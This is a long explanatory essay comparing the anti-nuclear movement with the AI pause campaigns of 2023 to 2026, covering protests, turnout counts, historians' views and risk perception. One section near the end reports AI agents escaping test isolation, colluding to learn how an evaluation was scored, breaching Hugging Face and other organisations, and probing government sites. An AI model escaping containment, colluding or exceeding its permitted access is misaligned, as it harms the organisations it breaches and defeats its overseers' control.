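# Whether the conditions that empowered anti-nuclear protest exist for AI pause campaigns

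## Two movements: protest against nuclear weapons and campaigns to pause AI

The anti-nuclear movement was organised public opposition to nuclear weapons. It started among scientists in 1945 and was strongest in two later periods, 1954 to 1963 and 1979 to 1987. AI pause campaigns are groups that want developers to halt, freeze or slow work on the most capable AI systems, either for a time or until the developers meet certain conditions. The first of these groups formed in 2023.

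Many people credit the anti-nuclear movement with helping to bring about the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground and the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles. Some AI campaigners now treat that record as a precedent. The Nation's *Freeze AI!*, an essay adapted from a 2026 book on the AI industry, recommends the American anti-nuclear campaign of the early 1980s as a model. Critics answer that anti-nuclear protest drew its strength from circumstances that do not exist for AI. The dispute is about conditions for influence, meaning circumstances that make protest more likely to change policy. A condition may be necessary or merely helpful, and sometimes another can take its place.

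### The anti-nuclear movement, 1945 to 1987

Some of the scientists who built the first atomic bombs were also the first to organise against them. In June 1945 a committee at the University of Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, urged the US government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. After the war, researchers from the bomb project's laboratories formed the Federation of American Scientists and founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They lobbied against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress passed a different one that set up a civilian commission. Their larger aim was international control of atomic energy, but that effort failed at the United Nations. This first wave consisted of a few thousand scientists who testified, lectured and wrote, without mass protests.

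Mass protest against nuclear weapons grew with concern about fallout, the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion throws into the air. On 1 March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of them died that September, and by the following summer more than 30 million people in Japan had signed a petition against hydrogen bombs. In the United States, the editor Norman Cousins and others founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) in 1957. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) followed in Britain early in 1958 and became known for its Easter march between London and the weapons research centre at Aldermaston. Several thousand people marched in the first year, and by the early 1960s most estimates put the closing rally in Trafalgar Square at 100,000 or more. On 1 November 1961,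 a new American group, Women Strike for Peace, called on women to leave their homes and jobs for a day, and claimed that 50,000 took part in 60 cities. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the test ban treaty in August 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and the protests shrank soon afterwards.

The third wave began when NATO decided in December 1979 to station 572 new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe from 1983 unless talks with the Soviet Union made them unnecessary. About 300,000 people demonstrated in Bonn in October 1981 and some 400,000 in Amsterdam the month after. In October 1983 around 550,000 demonstrated in The Hague, as did crowds in the hundreds of thousands in Bonn, London and Rome. The missiles still began to arrive that November.

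The American branch of this wave was the Freeze, the campaign of 1980 to 1984 for a mutual US-Soviet halt to testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student at MIT, published its founding text in 1980. That year Randy Kehler, a Vietnam draft resister, and other local activists got the proposal onto the ballot in three state senate districts of western Massachusetts. According to The Nation, 59 per cent of voters approved it, in districts that Ronald Reagan also carried. On 12 June 1982 an estimated one million people marched to Central Park in New York, then the largest protest in American history. Freeze propositions later passed almost everywhere they were on the ballot, in votes that covered about a third of the American electorate, and in 1983 the House of Representatives passed a symbolic freeze resolution by 278 to 149. The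 campaign faded after the 1984 election without achieving a formal freeze. In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which removed the disputed missiles on both sides. How much the protests contributed to the treaty is disputed.

### The AI pause campaigns

Street protest against frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the work of building their successors, began small. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023. The group held its first British protest that year outside the London office of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, quotes Joseph Miller, now director of PauseAI UK, as saying of the attendance, "There were just the two of us." By the autumn, the group was planning protests at seven locations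 in six countries for 21 October 2023, according to the notice *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*. Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported afterwards that the protests had gone ahead, and advertised another for 1 November at Bletchley Park, where the British government was about to hold a summit on AI safety.

PauseAI says it is active in more than 14 countries. It attracts people who fear that AI could end human life, many of them new to activism. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, a volunteer who suspended an astrophysics degree at Leicester to work on the issue.

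Stop the AI Race is a looser American venture organised by Michaël Trazzi. It grew out of a protest at Google DeepMind in September 2025 and asks the heads of the leading laboratories to promise a pause if all the others pause too. *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (Trazzi, 2026), posted before the group's first march of 2026, listed as partners PauseAI, a consumer boycott called QuitGPT, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and David Krueger for Evitable. Krueger, a machine-learning professor, campaigns through Evitable, a non-profit, against the race to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Some people around Stop the AI Race have gone further than marching. Futurism reports that one of them, Guido Reichstadter, had earlier held a 30-day hunger strike outside the AI company Anthropic.

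The newer groups have different origins. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug in Britain at the end of 2025. *Scream if you want to move slower!*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes the group's demand as legally binding citizens' assemblies on how AI should develop, so it is more an ally of the pause campaigns than one of them. It focuses on the harm AI already does to jobs, privacy, artists and the environment. People campaigning on these harms and people campaigning on the risk of human extinction from AI had mostly kept apart, and the London march of February 2026 was an attempt to bring them together.

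Irreplaceable made the same attempt in the United States with much larger partners. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that climate activists, civil rights leaders and leaders of national trade unions founded it, and that it launched in August 2026. Its aims range from ensuring that everyone will "benefit economically from AI" to preventing superintelligence. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 22 partner organisations, including National Nurses United, Public Citizen, Women's March, the youth climate group Sunrise Movement, Evitable and Stop the AI Race. PauseAI is not on the list. Vael Gates founded another partner, Humans in Control, in January 2026. Its stated aim is to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 election (Humans in Control, 2026).

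### The protests of 2026

On 28 February, marchers walked from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross to the offices of Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) called it the largest protest ever focused specifically on AI. Transformer's reporter heard as much about water use and stolen illustrations as about extinction. *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (Evans, 2026) is a columnist's less friendly account of the opening rally, and Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) is a volunteer's account of the day.

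Three weeks later, on 21 March, Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The crowd included academics and former laboratory employees (Dada, 2026, *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause*), and local television covered the start (Campbell, 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*). Trazzi claimed it was the biggest AI safety protest in US history, in a post reproduced in exchange4media's *Stop the AI Race*. The group marched again on 11 July, this time with a marching band, according to a participant's account (Sloan, 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*).

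In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI UK within days, and that the group protested at the gates of Downing Street on 15 September. Two days later Stop the AI Race rallied outside a technology conference in San Francisco (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

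The most widespread action of the year was Irreplaceable's walkout on Tuesday 20 October. WTXL, a Florida television station, reported that organisers wanted a pause on new AI development until the public had more say over the technology, a share of its economic benefits and stronger safety protections. It put the expected number of sites at more than 50. UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*, relaying the broadcaster France 24, gave a similar figure afterwards. Protesters' concerns varied by place. Students at Florida A&M University spoke about surveillance. Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* covered three sites in Colorado and reported that the Denver organiser wanted a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres. Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026) reported that the president of the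 Massachusetts Teachers Association talked about screens in schools at the State House rally in Boston. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported that students from several departments took part at the State University of New York's Purchase campus.

Protesters marched in London again on 21 November, from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, with PauseAI UK as the sole organiser. The Turkish outlets A News and Yeni Şafak covered the march, as did the Russian regional paper Подмосковье сегодня in *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу»* ("Put AI on pause"), which relied on the state news agency TASS.

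| Date (2026) | Place | Organiser | Turnout | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | About 300 at the peak | Transformer |
| | | | More than 300 | PauseAI, an organiser |
| | | | 500 over the whole day | Pull the Plug, an organiser, as reported by Transformer |
| | | | 100 at the opening rally | Evans, who attended |
| | | | "Thousands" | A volunteer for Extinction Rebellion UK |
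| 21 March | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Nearly 200 | Trazzi, the organiser, in exchange4media; also Dada |
| | | | "Dozens" | Campbell |
| 11 July | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | "Low hundreds" | Sloan, a marcher |
| 17 September | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About two dozen | Torrez |
| 20 October | More than 50 US sites | Irreplaceable and partners | About two dozen at OpenAI in San Francisco | KQED |
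| | | | Dozens at SUNY Purchase | News 12 |
| 21 November | London | PauseAI UK | "Hundreds" | A News; Yeni Şafak |
| | | | About 1,000 | TASS, in Подмосковье сегодня |

The counts for 28 February differ mainly because people counted different things. Evans described the rally before the march. Pull the Plug's 500 includes everyone who came at any point, including the discussion after the march. The volunteer's "thousands" is hard to believe, since neither organiser claimed anything near it. For the march itself, 300 is a fair figure. In San Francisco, the "dozens" were people outside Anthropic at the start. Dada's figure for the same day matches the one Trazzi had already posted, so it may not be independent. Stop The AI Race's event page lists 189 people as having gone, which is consistent with that figure, although the page counts registrations rather than people present.

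The evidence for November is less certain. The two Turkish reports share whole phrases and probably rest on one agency's account, while the figure of 1,000 comes from TASS alone. There is no national total for the October walkout. If the two dozen people in San Francisco were typical, 50 sites would make about 1,200 people, but one site is weak evidence of turnout at the others.

Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* announces another march, in central London on Saturday 5 December, with separate blocs for climate groups, trade unions, students and others. A people's assembly is to follow, according to Pull the Plug's *Let People Control AI*. Pull the Plug is demanding regulation and democratic oversight, but not a pause.

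### Scale and age

The largest AI protest in any one place drew between several hundred and a thousand people, while the anti-nuclear protest in New York in June 1982 drew perhaps a thousand times as many.

The AI campaigns' youth explains only part of that gap. PauseAI is more than three years old, while the Freeze went from Forsberg's text to the Central Park rally in just over two. CND drew tens of thousands to Trafalgar Square two years after its launch. But the Freeze built on peace organisations that had existed for decades, some of its supporters had marched against fallout twenty years before, and the bomb was already 35 years old. The first big marches in Britain and America came more than a decade after Hiroshima. By 1949, four years after the bombing, the scientists' campaign had largely run down and no mass movement had replaced it. Four years after the release of ChatGPT in November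 2022, the AI campaigns are early by comparison, having at least got people onto the street in 50 places on one day.

How a movement recruits is a better guide to what might come next than its age. The Freeze grew through organisations that already had members, above all churches. The historian Henry Maar, cited in The Nation, calls the Catholic bishops its "moral backbone". *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, an organiser's account of the March protest in San Francisco, says that virtually everyone there knew someone else who was going, and compares the work to getting friends to come and see your band. Irreplaceable is trying to recruit as the Freeze did, by listing unions and national organisations as partners. Judging by San Francisco in October, those partners had been more willing to lend their names than to bring their members, though Irreplaceable was then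 only about two months old.

PauseAI UK hopes to succeed through growth, and estimates that attendance at its protests doubles about every seven months. A reader of *One year of PauseAI UK* tested this estimate by extrapolating from the 300 marchers in February, which gives roughly 700 by 21 November, within the range of the counts for that day. In the group's scenario for success, a million people gather in Westminster and the prime minister feels obliged to open negotiations on a global pause. At one doubling every seven months, attendance would reach a million around the end of 2032.

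## The argument for and against expecting the same influence

People who cite the anti-nuclear movement as a precedent for AI pause campaigns and people who reject the comparison mostly agree that the movement's influence depended on certain conditions. They disagree about whether the AI campaigns have the same conditions.

1. Protest against nuclear weapons changed government policy.
2. It did so because certain conditions held.
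3. Those conditions hold for AI too (or they do not).
4. So AI pause campaigns can expect similar influence (or they cannot).

The pessimistic argument works only if the missing conditions are necessary for influence. A campaign that lacks a condition that is merely helpful has worse odds but could still succeed. Some conditions can also be replaced. Trade unions, for example, could in principle give an AI campaign the ready-made membership that churches gave the Nuclear Freeze campaign.

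The optimistic version has a different weakness, which is that AI campaigns could have every advantage the anti-nuclear movement had and still fail because of an obstacle that movement never faced. If protest never changed nuclear policy, neither version holds, and the nuclear record gives no reason to expect AI campaigns to succeed or to fail.

### Did protest change nuclear policy?

Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the worldwide disarmament movement, gives the movement much of the credit for arms control and for the absence of nuclear war since 1945. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues more narrowly that protest and lobbying pushed American presidents into arms talks they would otherwise have put off. Maar, the historian of the Freeze, credits Reagan and Gorbachev with standing up to the hawks but argues that public pressure made the peace of the late 1980s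 possible.

The sociologist David Meyer is more guarded in *How to Save the World*. He concludes that protest helped restrain testing, spending and some weapons systems, though campaigners nearly always got much less than they asked for. The campaign against antiballistic missiles preceded a treaty that strictly limited those missiles but not the rest of the arsenal. The number of nuclear tests rose after the 1963 test ban, because the treaty still allowed underground tests. By that measure, a comparable success for an AI pause campaign would be less than a pause, perhaps negotiations that start earlier than they otherwise would, or a ban on one dangerous practice while other development continues.

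It is hard to prove that protest caused even results of this size. Officials rarely admit that protesters influenced them, especially on national security, so Meyer thinks memoirs and interviews are of little use. He proposes looking instead for policy changes that are hard to explain without protest. But new weapons provoke protest, and protest also affects decisions about weapons. Results may also arrive years later, and if protest prevents something worse, there is nothing to observe. His method also depends on how many rival explanations the historian has considered. For the 1963 treaty, an obvious one is the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both governments the year before.

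### Reagan's change of tone

Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981 as a longtime critic of arms control. His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, told Congress that the United States needed forces able to "prevail" in a nuclear conflict, whereas the 1970s standard had been "sufficiency". In April 1982, as support for the Freeze surged, Reagan told a national radio audience that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and that he was with those who protested against nuclear war. In May he proposed new talks on long-range weapons, and the talks opened in June.

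The best evidence that the Freeze influenced Reagan is what his staff said in private. The Nation quotes his communications director as saying that many in the administration saw the Freeze as a "dagger" aimed at its defence policies. The national security adviser, William Clark, wrote that the activists had the administration's attention and that this "should be kept secret". These remarks are credible because neither man had any reason to flatter the movement.

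They show that the Freeze worried the White House, but not that it changed what the White House did. Within months Reagan was calling the Freeze a Soviet plot, though the FBI and the CIA found no evidence of one. Military spending kept rising, and the new missiles reached Europe on schedule.

Sceptics explain the later thaw in other ways. Reagan's admirers credit the build-up, arguing that the Soviet Union agreed to scrap its missiles because it faced American ones. If protesters had stopped the deployment in 1983, they say, the United States would have had nothing to trade four years later. The political scientist Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), dated the change in Reagan's policy to January 1984 and traced it to events that had alarmed him the previous autumn, including a NATO exercise that some in Moscow may have taken for preparations for war, and *The Day After*, a television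 film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Reagan wrote in his diary that the film left him "greatly depressed".

*The Day After* could also count in the movement's favour. Meyer treats such films as partly a product of protest, and a Freeze activist ran the film's publicity without the network's knowledge. But the film's makers had meant it to be apolitical, and Reagan saw it before the broadcast, so the publicity campaign cannot account for his reaction.

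The evidence supports the fairly modest claim that the Freeze changed the president's language in 1982 and probably brought the talks forward. Its part in the 1987 treaty depends on a longer chain of causes. Meyer argues that the administration's return to arms control gave Gorbachev leverage for his reforms at home, and that those reforms helped to end the Cold War. That may be right, but it also required a change of Soviet leader in 1985, which the movement neither caused nor could have planned for.

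### Conditions that also went with failure

Anyone who lists the features of the test ban campaign and the Freeze, and then checks AI against the list, risks what social scientists call selecting on success, or drawing conclusions from successful cases alone. Even if every successful campaign against nuclear weapons had prominent scientists on its side, that would not show that the scientists mattered, because the failed campaigns may have had them too.

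During the first wave of anti-nuclear activism, visible harm and dissenting scientists were not enough to secure international control of nuclear technology without Soviet agreement. In 1945 the harm was plain to see, some of the bomb's makers were campaigning, and governments took radical ideas seriously. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews studies of those years, including one by Zaidi and Dafoe, which found that the shock of the bomb led people to consider proposals that would normally have seemed naive. The United States presented one of these, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations. It would have put an international body in charge of all dangerous nuclear activity. Support for the plan faded because of Cold War rivalry, worries about sovereignty and domestic politics, and the Soviet Union saw it as a way to lock in American dominance.

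Western Europe in 1983 is a second case. Protesters there made a single, specific demand of their elected governments, which was to refuse the new missiles. They drew larger crowds, relative to population, than the Freeze did, but the governments accepted the missiles anyway.

In a third example, the present day, public attention has faded although the danger remains. About 12,000 nuclear weapons still exist, in at least nine countries. In 2023 the Doomsday Clock, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' symbolic estimate of how close humanity is to catastrophe, stood at 90 seconds to midnight, compared with 17 minutes in 1991. Yet when a peace group marched to a weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, on the eve of that year's Hiroshima anniversary, Meyer could count no more than a couple of dozen people in the group's photographs.

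Meyer attributes these swings to political opportunity, the openings that politics offers outsiders at a particular time. Most of the time, specialists in and around government settle nuclear policy among themselves, and each faction is content because it expects a hearing. When a new weapon appears or arms talks collapse, one faction is shut out and takes its argument to the public. Its members bring expertise and access, and activists who have worked in obscurity for years gain an audience. Once the government responds with negotiations or milder language, moderate supporters conclude that the institutions are working again and stop protesting.

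In the early 1980s, the opening for protest came from the failure of the SALT II arms treaty and the Reagan administration's talk of prevailing in a nuclear war. Meyer thinks such shifts explain more of the rise and fall of protest than activists' tactics do. If he is right, an AI campaign could copy the Freeze's tactics exactly and still come at the wrong moment, and a condition missing for AI in 2026 may be present a few years later.

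The nuclear record covers only a handful of campaigns, and their outcomes have far more possible causes than that, so nobody can work out from it how much each condition contributed. It can still show that a condition was not necessary, if a campaign succeeded without it, or not sufficient, if a campaign failed with it.

### The Freeze as a model

In The Nation, the journalist Garrison Lovely argues that the Freeze solved a problem AI campaigners still have. Nuclear policy in 1980 belonged to a small circle of experts, whom Kehler called a "nuclear priesthood". Forsberg's proposal was simple enough for anyone to judge, and it asked both superpowers to freeze their arsenals, so people could support it without favouring unilateral disarmament. Lovely sees a similar priesthood in AI, where people worried about the technology have mostly preferred technical proposals and private lobbying to movement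 politics. He thinks the public can object to what AI companies are trying to build without understanding the mathematics.

The idea that ordinary people may judge expert matters was also common during the Freeze. Meyer quotes a 1982 newspaper column in which Russell Baker observed that nuclear strategy was no harder than economics, a subject on which Reagan had just urged every voter to have an opinion.

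Lovely's larger claim is that a movement can make unthinkable outcomes possible. He points to the 1986 Reykjavik summit, where Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to begin abolishing nuclear weapons, and to the two countries' later cuts of more than 80 per cent in their arsenals. He wants readers to remember this when someone dismisses an AI treaty as a pipe dream. But Reykjavik is weak evidence for the power of protest. The Freeze had been fading for two years by then, and the talks broke down because Reagan would not give up his planned missile defence system. The evidence from 1982 is still the best support for Lovely's view.

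He concedes that the Freeze had "some obvious advantages". Its supporters did not have to prove that the danger existed, and they could draw on people who had been organising against nuclear weapons for decades. Critics of the comparison stress the first advantage, while the second is probably replaceable.

### The case against the comparison

In September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* published an essay on the limits of the nuclear analogy for AI. It also appeared in Russian, in Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, and in a Romanian summary, Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* ("The atomic bomb is not a model for governing AI"). The essay accepts that AI, like nuclear technology, is powerful, hard to control and useful for both good and harm, but argues that AI has had no event like Hiroshima and Nagasaki to turn fear into political action.

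They consider the most likely candidates, the recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that their models had got out of test environments and reached the internet without permission. They doubt that these incidents, though alarming to Washington, can produce the lasting public pressure that a system of oversight would need, because the incidents were remote from most people's lives and caused no large-scale damage.

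Mass protest began only with the fallout of 1954, so Hiroshima did not directly produce lasting pressure either. The lack of an AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima is therefore a smaller handicap than the essay implies, although the lack of an AI equivalent of fallout may be a serious one.

The essay's second objection is that private companies are building AI, with strong commercial incentives and at a speed governments struggle to match, whereas states built the bomb and still control it. According to the essay, the nuclear success story is also too flattering. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under American pressure, Sweden and Switzerland did so largely because of the cost, and India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built the bomb anyway. If pressure from powerful states, expense and luck explain most of the restraint, protest explains less of it. This challenges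 the precedent itself as well as its application to AI.

Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, argues in War on the Rocks that single individuals hold alarming power over both nuclear weapons and AI. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that others go on to use for harm. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order. Company heads answer to investors, and their business depends on spreading the technology widely, whereas armies keep warheads under strict custody. Gibbons concludes that only regulation binding on every company will be enough. For protesters, this means that they cannot vote out the head of an AI company and may have to win over a government first.

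The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that AI development is spread over tens of firms and countries. This is truer of AI in general than of frontier AI, since the marchers in London and San Francisco could walk to several of the leading companies. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue more broadly, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, that policy built on the nuclear comparison is conceptually flawed because AI is a general-purpose technology.

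Most of this criticism concerns treaties and inspection agencies. Hatz sorted 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history into four problem areas, none of which is protest. She also points out that even a loose analogy can be useful, because people can use it to warn against approaches that failed or to make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. Lovely partly uses the Freeze this way, and differences between AI and the bomb barely weaken that use. They matter much more to a forecast that pause campaigns will have similar influence, because the forecast depends on the relevant conditions matching.

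### Nine conditions

The dispute turns on nine conditions. The first five are things a campaign is better off having:

- harm that people can see and that they dread;
- a danger that people can still act against before it strikes;
- scientists from the field who dissent publicly;
- a concrete demand;
- a decision-maker whom protest can reach.

The other four are obstacles, and a campaign's prospects are better where they are weak:

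- benefits that the public would have to give up;
- opposition from an industry with money at stake;
- a rival who may not stop;
- party loyalties that divide potential supporters.

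## Visible harm and dread

The first of the nine conditions is harm that people can see and dread. Radioactive fallout was the harm that did most to start mass protest against nuclear weapons, though nobody can see, smell or taste it. People became aware of it because scientists found it in fish, milk and finally children's teeth. AI had caused several kinds of harm by late 2026, but people dispute whether any of it could help a pause campaign as fallout helped the campaign for a test ban.

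### Dread and unknown risk

In the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues in Oregon studied why the public feared some technologies far more than their death tolls seemed to justify. They asked students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a business club and professional risk assessors to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine scales. The scales covered how voluntary, new and controllable the risk is, how well scientists and the people exposed understand it, how soon it kills, how often it is fatal, whether it kills people one at a time or many together, and whether people can think about it calmly or with dread.

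The researchers averaged the ratings for each hazard and checked which scales rose and fell together. A later version covered 81 hazards on 18 scales. Factor analysis, a statistical technique that replaces overlapping measures with a few underlying ones, reduced much of the pattern to two scores. A hazard scores high on dread risk if people see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and imposed on them. It scores high on unknown risk if they see it as new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science and slow to cause harm.

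Nuclear hazards scored badly for both dread and unknown risk. In the first version of the study, people rated nuclear power at or near the worst end of every scale. In the larger version, nuclear war was among the most dreaded hazards. Fallout also scored high on dread, and it scored higher than nuclear war on unknown risk. Slovic found that dread mattered more politically, because people who dreaded a hazard also wanted the government to regulate it strictly.

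Later work supports dread better than unknown risk, so dread is the safer basis for comparing AI with the bomb. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) reports ratings of 1,004 risks, including artificial intelligence, on nine scales like Slovic's. One underlying dimension, close to his dread factor, correlated at 0.82 with how risky people thought each thing was. A second dimension explained barely more than the third, fourth or fifth, and the scales for newness and unfamiliarity did not group together as they had in Slovic's data.

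Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a guide for journalists, lists invisibility among the things that make a hazard more frightening. But people must first learn that the hazard exists.

### How bad, how visible, how salient

Arguments about whether AI has had an event comparable to Hiroshima often confuse a harm's severity, visibility and salience. Severity is how much damage the harm does or could do. Visibility is how easily ordinary people can perceive it and trace it to its source. Salience is how high it ranks among their concerns.

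Public concern about a risk does not always match its size. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) sought to explain why risks that experts consider minor often provoke strong public concern. It proposed that news coverage, institutions and social groups amplify some hazards and dampen others. Fallout and nuclear war illustrate both effects. Fallout from tests added little to most people's risk of cancer, yet it brought on the first mass protests. A nuclear war would have killed vastly more people, but few people marched in the 1970s, although the danger of one persisted.

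### Fallout, milk and teeth

The 1954 test that contaminated the *Lucky Dragon*, code-named Bravo, took place at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers had expected a yield of about six megatons, but the actual yield was fifteen. Wind carried radioactive coral dust over inhabited islands and over the boat, which was fishing outside the danger zone the Americans had declared. White ash fell for hours on its 23 crew, who developed radiation sickness. When one of them died, American officials blamed hepatitis.

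By then the boat's catch had gone to market, and Japanese inspectors had found radioactive tuna on many other vessels. Fallout from a test thousands of kilometres away had reached people's food.

Fallout from hydrogen bomb tests reached Americans through milk. A hydrogen bomb lifts radioactive material so high that it comes down over months and years, far from the test site. This material includes strontium-90, which the body treats much like calcium. The Committee for Nuclear Information's *Baby Tooth Survey original booklet* explained to parents that rain and snow carry strontium-90 into the soil, plants take it up, and cows eat the plants and pass it into their milk. People got about half of their dietary strontium-90 from milk, and it settled in their bones and teeth.

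The committee that published the booklet was a group of scientists and other citizens formed in St Louis in April 1958. That December it started the Baby Tooth Survey, directed by the physician Louise Reiss. The survey used milk teeth, which families already had. These teeth form before birth and in the first year of life, and they keep the strontium-90 they absorb then. A tooth that falls out at six or seven is therefore a sample of the contamination around the time of the child's birth, provided someone records when and where the child was born.

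Volunteers gave out forms and collected those details from parents. Children sent their teeth through schools, churches, scout groups, libraries and dentists, and each received a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science". The Becker Medical Library at Washington University in St Louis says almost 15,000 teeth arrived in the first year. Estimates of the total by 1970 range from just under 300,000 to 320,000. Researchers at the university's dental school measured the strontium-90 in the teeth. Groups in New York, the Gulf Coast states, Canada and Germany copied the survey.

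Strontium-90 in the teeth rose and fell with the number of bomb tests. *Incisors in the heartland*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that the average St Louis child born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as one born in 1950. The Becker Medical Library gives a hundredfold rise for children born between 1945 and 1965, which is larger because it starts from a year with almost no fallout. Nuclear fission is the only significant source of strontium-90, so the bombs were the only plausible cause.

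The survey measured exposure. UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* reports that the researchers did not follow the children to see whether they fell sick, and that about 100,000 of the teeth were never used. Parents were alarmed because a substance from weapons was in their children's bodies, even though they had no count of the children it had harmed.

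The survey's influence on the treaty is less clear. The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) claims that the survey ultimately persuaded President Kennedy to sign. PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage*, though also written by admirers of the survey, says more cautiously that the committee sent results to Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, and that Kennedy was already seeking a test ban. The timing also counts against the stronger claim. Children born in 1963 did not start losing their teeth until about 1969, so nobody knew the fiftyfold figure when the treaty was signed. The early results, published in 1961, covered children born in the first half of the 1950s and showed a smaller rise.

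Kennedy used the same fear to sell the treaty. In his television address of 26 July 1963, he granted that the number of children and grandchildren with "cancer in their bones" might seem "statistically small" but said that it should concern everyone. Most likely, the teeth and the government's own measurements of milk made it easier for Kennedy to defend a treaty he already wanted.

### What the treaty left in place

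The 1963 treaty dealt with the harm people could see. Testing moved underground and strontium-90 declined in milk and newborn children, but weapons development continued. The United States used underground tests to develop new warheads, including those for missiles that carried several at once. About three-quarters of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place underground. France and China did not sign the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

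People had marched because of fallout, and most of them stopped once it was going away. The campaign's leaders had wanted the test ban as a first step towards disarmament, but they had recruited much of their following with a danger that governments could remove without disarming. An AI campaign that recruits through a visible harm could likewise lose much of its support if governments fix that harm without pausing AI development.

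### The agent incidents of 2026

The closest AI has come to an accident like Bravo was in July 2026, when AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a security evaluation run by OpenAI. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation would be scored.

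Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests it had set up wrongly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed American government websites over the summer (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, 2026).

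In these incidents, as with Bravo, the people in charge misjudged what they had built, and the effects went beyond the area they had set aside for the test. The incidents also led OpenAI to stop training its most capable models for a time. But the direct victims were organisations and their security staff. Nothing from the breached systems reached ordinary households the way strontium-90 did through milk.

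That could change, but if the nuclear case is a guide, it may take years. After Bravo, it took more than four years for the Baby Tooth Survey to start and nine for the treaty to come.

### Harm closer to home

Other harms from AI have affected families. In February 2024 a 14-year-old in Florida, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI has denied liability.

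These deaths drew public attention that warnings of extinction had not. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, that year's statement on extinction risk signed by leading scientists and executives, and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on the suicides.

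Job losses affect more people and are harder to trace. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), found that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. This gap is statistical, so a graduate who cannot find work may suspect AI but has no proof comparable to the strontium-90 in a tooth. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people in their focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

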